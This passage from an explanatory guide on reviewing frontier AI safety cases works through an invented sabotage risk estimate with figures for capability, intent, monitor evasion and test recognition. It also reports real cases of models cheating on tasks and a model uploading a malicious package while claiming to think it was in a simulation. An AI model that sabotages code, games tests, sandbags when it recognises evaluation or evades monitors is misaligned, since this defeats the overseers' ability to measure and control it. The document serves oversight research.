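The best-known American law on the subject is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it because they hold most of the technical expertise, while government bodies have powers to verify their claims. The law is partly meant to produce evidence for later laws, since legislating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may mean acting too late. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

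This order resembles Cotra's, with disclosure first and firmer standards later, but verification is still weak. Ziosi et al. think California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. They also disclose that one of them has since joined Anthropic and that an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. Readers need to know about such connections to allow for them, although neither move shows that the analysis is biased.

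Britain has less in place, as the House of Commons committee found in *Guardrails for growth*. It listed gaps in safety evidence before release and in independent verification. These need to be filled together, because a verifier with no right to see the evidence could do little more than review the developer's written account.

Verification also achieves little if nobody acts on the findings. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it or without crediting the evaluator, so the true share of findings without such a response is probably lower. However, outsiders can't distinguish these cases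 from problems that were never fixed. The researchers recommend formal mechanisms for access, response and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as drugs, energy and finance.

### What to state about access in the verdict

Readers of a verdict need enough information to apply their own discount. A reviewer should state:

- which documents, data and people they had access to, and whether they could run the model
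- what they asked for and didn't get, with the developer's reason
- who could veto or edit the review, whether anyone did, and whether any conclusion changed
- which conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see
- who paid, what else the developer supplied, and any past or expected jobs with it
- how many people worked on the review and for how long
- whether the developer commissioned other reviews of the same case

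In its *Frontier Risk Report*, which involved four companies, METR stated in one sentence that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A statement like this gives readers much more information than unexplained redactions do.

If hidden evidence matters, the reviewer should give two levels of confidence, one based on everything they saw and one based only on what they can publish. Suppose these are 95% and 75%, and the board requires 90% to approve a release. The board can approve it if it has seen the same evidence as the reviewer. If it has seen only the published part, it is relying on the reviewer's judgement for the other 20 points, and should ask a second reviewer to examine the hidden evidence before deciding.

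## A review worked through with numbers

The following case shows how the steps of a review fit together. The developer, the model and all the figures are invented.

The developer wants to use its new model as a coding agent throughout the company for six months. It claims that the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing severe harm through sabotage in that time. Severe harm means losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths. Before the review, the company's board decided that it would accept a risk of up to 1 in 1,000.

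According to the developer, severe harm requires three things. The model must be capable of sabotaging important code (5%), it must try to (1%), and oversight must miss the attempt (2%). Each figure assumes that the conditions before it hold, so the developer multiplies them:

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

The company would withdraw the model as soon as it caught an attempt, so only the first attempt counts. The arithmetic is correct, but the reviewer still has to check the three inputs and consider whether they could all be wrong together.

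### Replacing the three figures

**Capability.** The model failed all 60 sabotage tasks that the developer gave it in a copy of the developer's codebase. This puts its success rate on such tasks below 5% with 95% confidence. In its calculation, the developer used that 5% as the chance that the model has the capability, which is a different quantity. The developer also relies on argument, rather than measurement, to get from these failures to a conclusion about deployment.

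As in the earlier breakout example, the reviewer starts with even odds that the model has the capability and assumes a 30% chance that a capable model would fail all 60 tasks, here because of poor prompting or unrepresentative tasks. The likelihood ratio of about 3.2 leaves a 24% chance that the model has the capability.

**Intent.** The developer's 1% rests entirely on the arguments that nothing in training rewarded sabotage and that the previous model never attempted any. Real models do misbehave in ways their developers did not intend. In its review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, METR noted that the model cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks. Cheating is much milder than sabotage, so that rate doesn't apply to sabotage. METR also objected that Anthropic never said how much or what kind of misbehaviour would be incompatible with its claim that the model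 had no dangerous goals. The invented developer hasn't said this either.

The reviewer's prior is centred at 10%, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, so they think the figure is probably between 3% and 30%. They think the developer's argument could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so shrinkage gives it a weight of 0.2. The resulting average is between 10% and 11%, which the reviewer rounds to 10%. The prior alone would have given an average of about 18%, so the developer still gets some credit for the argument.

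**Missed detection.** The developer told the model to sabotage 100 ordinary tasks without attracting attention, and the developer's monitor flagged 98 of them. This gives 95% confidence that the monitor would miss no more than about 6% of sabotage like this, though real sabotage might look different.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) deals with a similar problem in software that detects cones. The software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. The researchers converted these counts into degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add to 1. Because the sample was large, uncertainty came to only 0.0008. They then increased it to allow for doubts such as not knowing enough about the quality of the data.

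The reviewer makes a similar allowance. They think there is a 75% chance that the planted sabotage was realistic, in which case the 2% holds. Otherwise, they expect the monitor to miss 75% of real attempts:

0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 75% ≈ 20%

The reviewer also checks how much of the model's work the monitor covers. METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. A monitor that covered only 10% of the work would miss at least 90% of attempts spread evenly across it, however well it did in tests. The hypothetical developer monitors everything, so the reviewer keeps the 20% figure.

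With the new figures, the product is 0.24 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0048, or 0.48%. This is 480 times the developer's figure.

### One cause that undermines all three

The reviewer has so far treated the doubts about the three figures as separate, but they could share a cause. If the model recognises tests, it could have deliberately failed the capability tasks, behaved well whenever staff were assessing it, and made its planted sabotage easy to catch. The developer lists this possibility as a limitation but does not increase its total to account for it.

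METR found a similar connection in the Opus 4.6 report. METR's doubts about the alignment assessment weakened Anthropic's case on three of the eight pathways to catastrophe: deliberately poor safety research, corrupted training data and distorted government decisions. METR also thought a signal that triggers misbehaviour in a model might work on its monitors too.

In the invented case, the reviewer assigns a 2% chance to a shared cause of this kind and a 25% chance of severe harm if it is present. The 25% is what the reviewer would get if capability, intent and missed detection were each about 63% likely in that event. The total is then:

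0.98 × 0.48% + 0.02 × 25% = 0.97%, or about 1%

| Illustrative figure | Developer | Support | Measured or argued | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the capability | 5% | 60 failed tasks | Failures measured, relevance to deployment argued | 24% |
| It would try | 1% | Reasoning about training and the previous model | Argued | 10% |
| Oversight would miss it | 2% | 98 of 100 planted attempts caught | Catches measured, realism argued | 20% |
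| All three | 0.001% | Multiplication | Calculated | 0.48% |
| A shared cause undermines all three | Left out | None | Assumed absent | 2%, with a 25% chance of harm |
| Total risk | 0.001% | | | About 1% |

The reviewer's total is about a thousand times the developer's and ten times the board's limit.

### What better evidence would change

The reviewer changes the inputs and recalculates, because a single total doesn't show the developer what to work on. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* criticised DeepMind for not doing this kind of sensitivity analysis for deliberate underperformance. The shares in the table below may not add up exactly because of rounding.

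| Change to the reviewer's illustrative figures | Risk without the shared cause | Risk from the shared cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47% | 0.50% | 0.97% |
| Capability falls to 5% | 0.10% | 0.50% | 0.60% |
| Intent falls to 1% | 0.05% | 0.50% | 0.55% |
| Missed detection falls to 2% | 0.05% | 0.50% | 0.55% |
| All three fall to the developer's figures | 0.001% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Shared cause falls to 0.2% | 0.48% | 0.05% | 0.53% |
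| Capability falls to 5% and shared cause to 0.2% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| As above, and missed detection falls to 5% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

If much better tests cut the chance of capability from 24% to 5%, the total would fall only to about 0.6%, and more than four-fifths of that would come from the shared cause. Even if the developer were right about all three figures, the total would still be 0.5%, five times the limit.

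Resolving the shared cause alone wouldn't be enough either, since that leaves 0.53%. But the reviewer should ask about it next, because better capability tests would be weaker evidence if the model could recognise those too. The answer could also change the total a lot.

One way to investigate is to change the cues that suggest a test. Anthropic did this after an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, and the model still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. This result was worrying, and it was evidence that the model's belief in a simulation didn't fully explain its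 actions.

The invented developer could run its tests with and without such cues. Suppose the behaviour would change in 90% of cases where the shared cause is present and in 10% of cases where it isn't. If the behaviour stayed the same, the chance of the shared cause would fall from 2% to about 0.2%, and the total would fall to 0.54%. If it changed, the chance of the shared cause would rise to about 16%, and the total to more than 4%.

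This experiment could miss a model that recognises a test from something the testers hadn't thought to change. METR's recommendations to Anthropic suggest further checks:

- train a model to hide misaligned reasoning and measure how well it can do so
- keep some alignment tests aside that nobody uses to improve the model
- have people attack the monitoring and code review to find their weaknesses

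The reviewer should also vary all the inputs together. Suppose the favourable values are 15% for capability, 3% for intent and 10% for missed detection, with a 0.5% chance of a shared cause that leads to harm 10% of the time. The total risk is just under 0.1%. With unfavourable values of 40%, 20%, 40%, 5% and 50%, in the same order, it is about 5.5%. The risk meets the board's limit only if nearly every input is favourable, so the reviewer can reject the claim without knowing the exact total.

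### The possible verdicts

A reviewer can do more than approve or reject the whole case. METR grades the main claims in a report separately on whether the developer has explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim. It calls an issue "critical" only if it is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion.

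**Accept** means the reviewer agrees that the evidence supports the claim for the stated use and period, and that no unanswered doubt could change the decision. In the invented case, the developer would need to make several of the improvements in the table before the reviewer could accept it.

In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's automated-research claim for Opus 4.6 but not the argument for it, because outside evidence supported the claim better than Anthropic's argument did. In its claim-by-claim grading, METR was "uncertain" whether showing that the model couldn't fully automate research was enough to establish a low risk. The reviewer of the invented case has no outside evidence that could justify a similar verdict.

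The reviewer can **accept something narrower**, such as a weaker claim, a shorter period or a more restricted use. Halving the period wouldn't necessarily halve the risk, because sabotage by the model might happen in the first week. A shorter period mainly keeps the evidence from going out of date.

Restricting how the model is used could help more. To bring a risk of about 1% below 0.1%, a restriction would have to prevent about 90% of the harm, or 98% under the unfavourable inputs. Disconnecting the model from the company's other systems might achieve this. Unlike good behaviour in a test, a missing network connection doesn't depend on what the model intends, though staff could still carry its code elsewhere.

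A narrower verdict should also state what it leaves out. Mowshowitz thought it odd that Anthropic's August risk report excluded cyber risks from its core threat models. A reader who saw only a "low" rating could easily assume the rating covered cyber risks.

**Reject.** The case doesn't support the claim, and no narrower version is acceptable or worth assessing yet. A reviewer can reach this verdict early. DeepMind's reviewers said that if they had been working closely with the company, they could have quickly rejected the case over problems they found very early on, and asked for the missing information before spending more time. The invented reviewer could likewise have returned the case after noticing the misuse of the 5%.

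A developer can revise a rejected case. METR's review of the 2025 pilot report originally listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic made changes and answered questions, METR published a version that listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new.

### A sample verdict

For the invented case, the reviewers might write:

> The reviewers do not accept that the model has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing severe harm through sabotage during six months of company-wide use. They estimate the chance at about 1%, roughly ten times the board's limit of 0.1%, with a plausible range of 0.1% to 6%. About half of the estimate comes from the possibility that the model recognises tests, which the developer mentioned but did not investigate. The reviewers accept that the risk is below 0.1% if, for three months, the model only writes prototypes on disconnected machines and staff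 do not move its code to any other system. This acceptance ends early if the developer retrains the model or anyone breaks the restrictions. Before asking for wider use, the developer should test whether the model behaves differently when it has less reason to suspect a test. The reviewers read all the test records and inspected the disconnected machines, but could not run the model themselves. Apart from the test counts, all the figures are judgements. The verdict does not cover honest mistakes by the model or misuse by staff.

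A reader could follow the decision without the number in the paragraph. A published verdict would also need a fuller account of access. Jurkovic and colleagues open their review with their account of access, before any findings.

### Common errors in weighing

False precision is a common error. The calculation gives 0.97%, but only the test counts are known to two digits. If the board's limit had been 1%, a reviewer might have reported that the model passed, even though slightly different guesses would have made it fail. Anthropic's public statement in August that its research was not yet twice as fast had the same weakness.

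*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* acknowledges that credible figures are very difficult to obtain, but says that trying to obtain them should still improve safety cases. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the deeper problem that nobody has imagined many of the harms frontier AI could cause. It argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning if people can't list the possible outcomes. Missing harms matter more when a reviewer accepts a safety case than when a reviewer rejects one. The invented reviewer estimated the risk from sabotage alone and found it too high, and any harms missing from the list could only add to that risk. A developer that wants a general claim of safety accepted has to address the missing harms too.

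Reviewers can also count the same doubt twice. The invented reviewer left test recognition out of the 30% chance that a capable model would fail anyway, because it has its own line in the calculation. If the reviewer had instead doubled the figures for capability, intent and missed detection to allow for test recognition, and then added the shared cause as well, the total would have risen from about 1% to more than 4%. Caution belongs in the board's limit, because rounding every figure up "to be safe" has a similar effect when the increases multiply. Raising 24%, 10% and 20% to 30%, 15% and 30% nearly triples the product.

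A reviewer should test the claims they favor as strictly as the ones they dislike. The developer could fairly object that the reviewer's 2% and 25% for the shared cause have no more evidence behind them than its own 1% for intent, so the reviewer should test lower values. If the shared cause had only a 0.5% chance of being present and led to harm 10% of the time, the total would be 0.53%, which is still over the limit. A reviewer who wanted to approve the model could also be selective, by correcting the capability figure but keeping the developer's other two and leaving out the shared cause. The result would be about 1 in 21,000, well within the limit.

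The last error is to treat an unanswered doubt as improbable. Developers often list a doubt but leave their conclusion unchanged, in effect giving the doubt a probability of zero. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe." Readers need to know how much more prevalent it would have to be to change the rating.

The invented reviewer's 2% is a better estimate than zero, but it doesn't resolve the doubt. If the shared cause leads to harm 25% of the time, a 0.4% probability of that cause is enough to use up the board's entire limit of 0.1%. Nobody has shown that the probability is lower than that, so the doubt must stay in the verdict as an open question, even if a more optimistic guess would bring the total under the limit.
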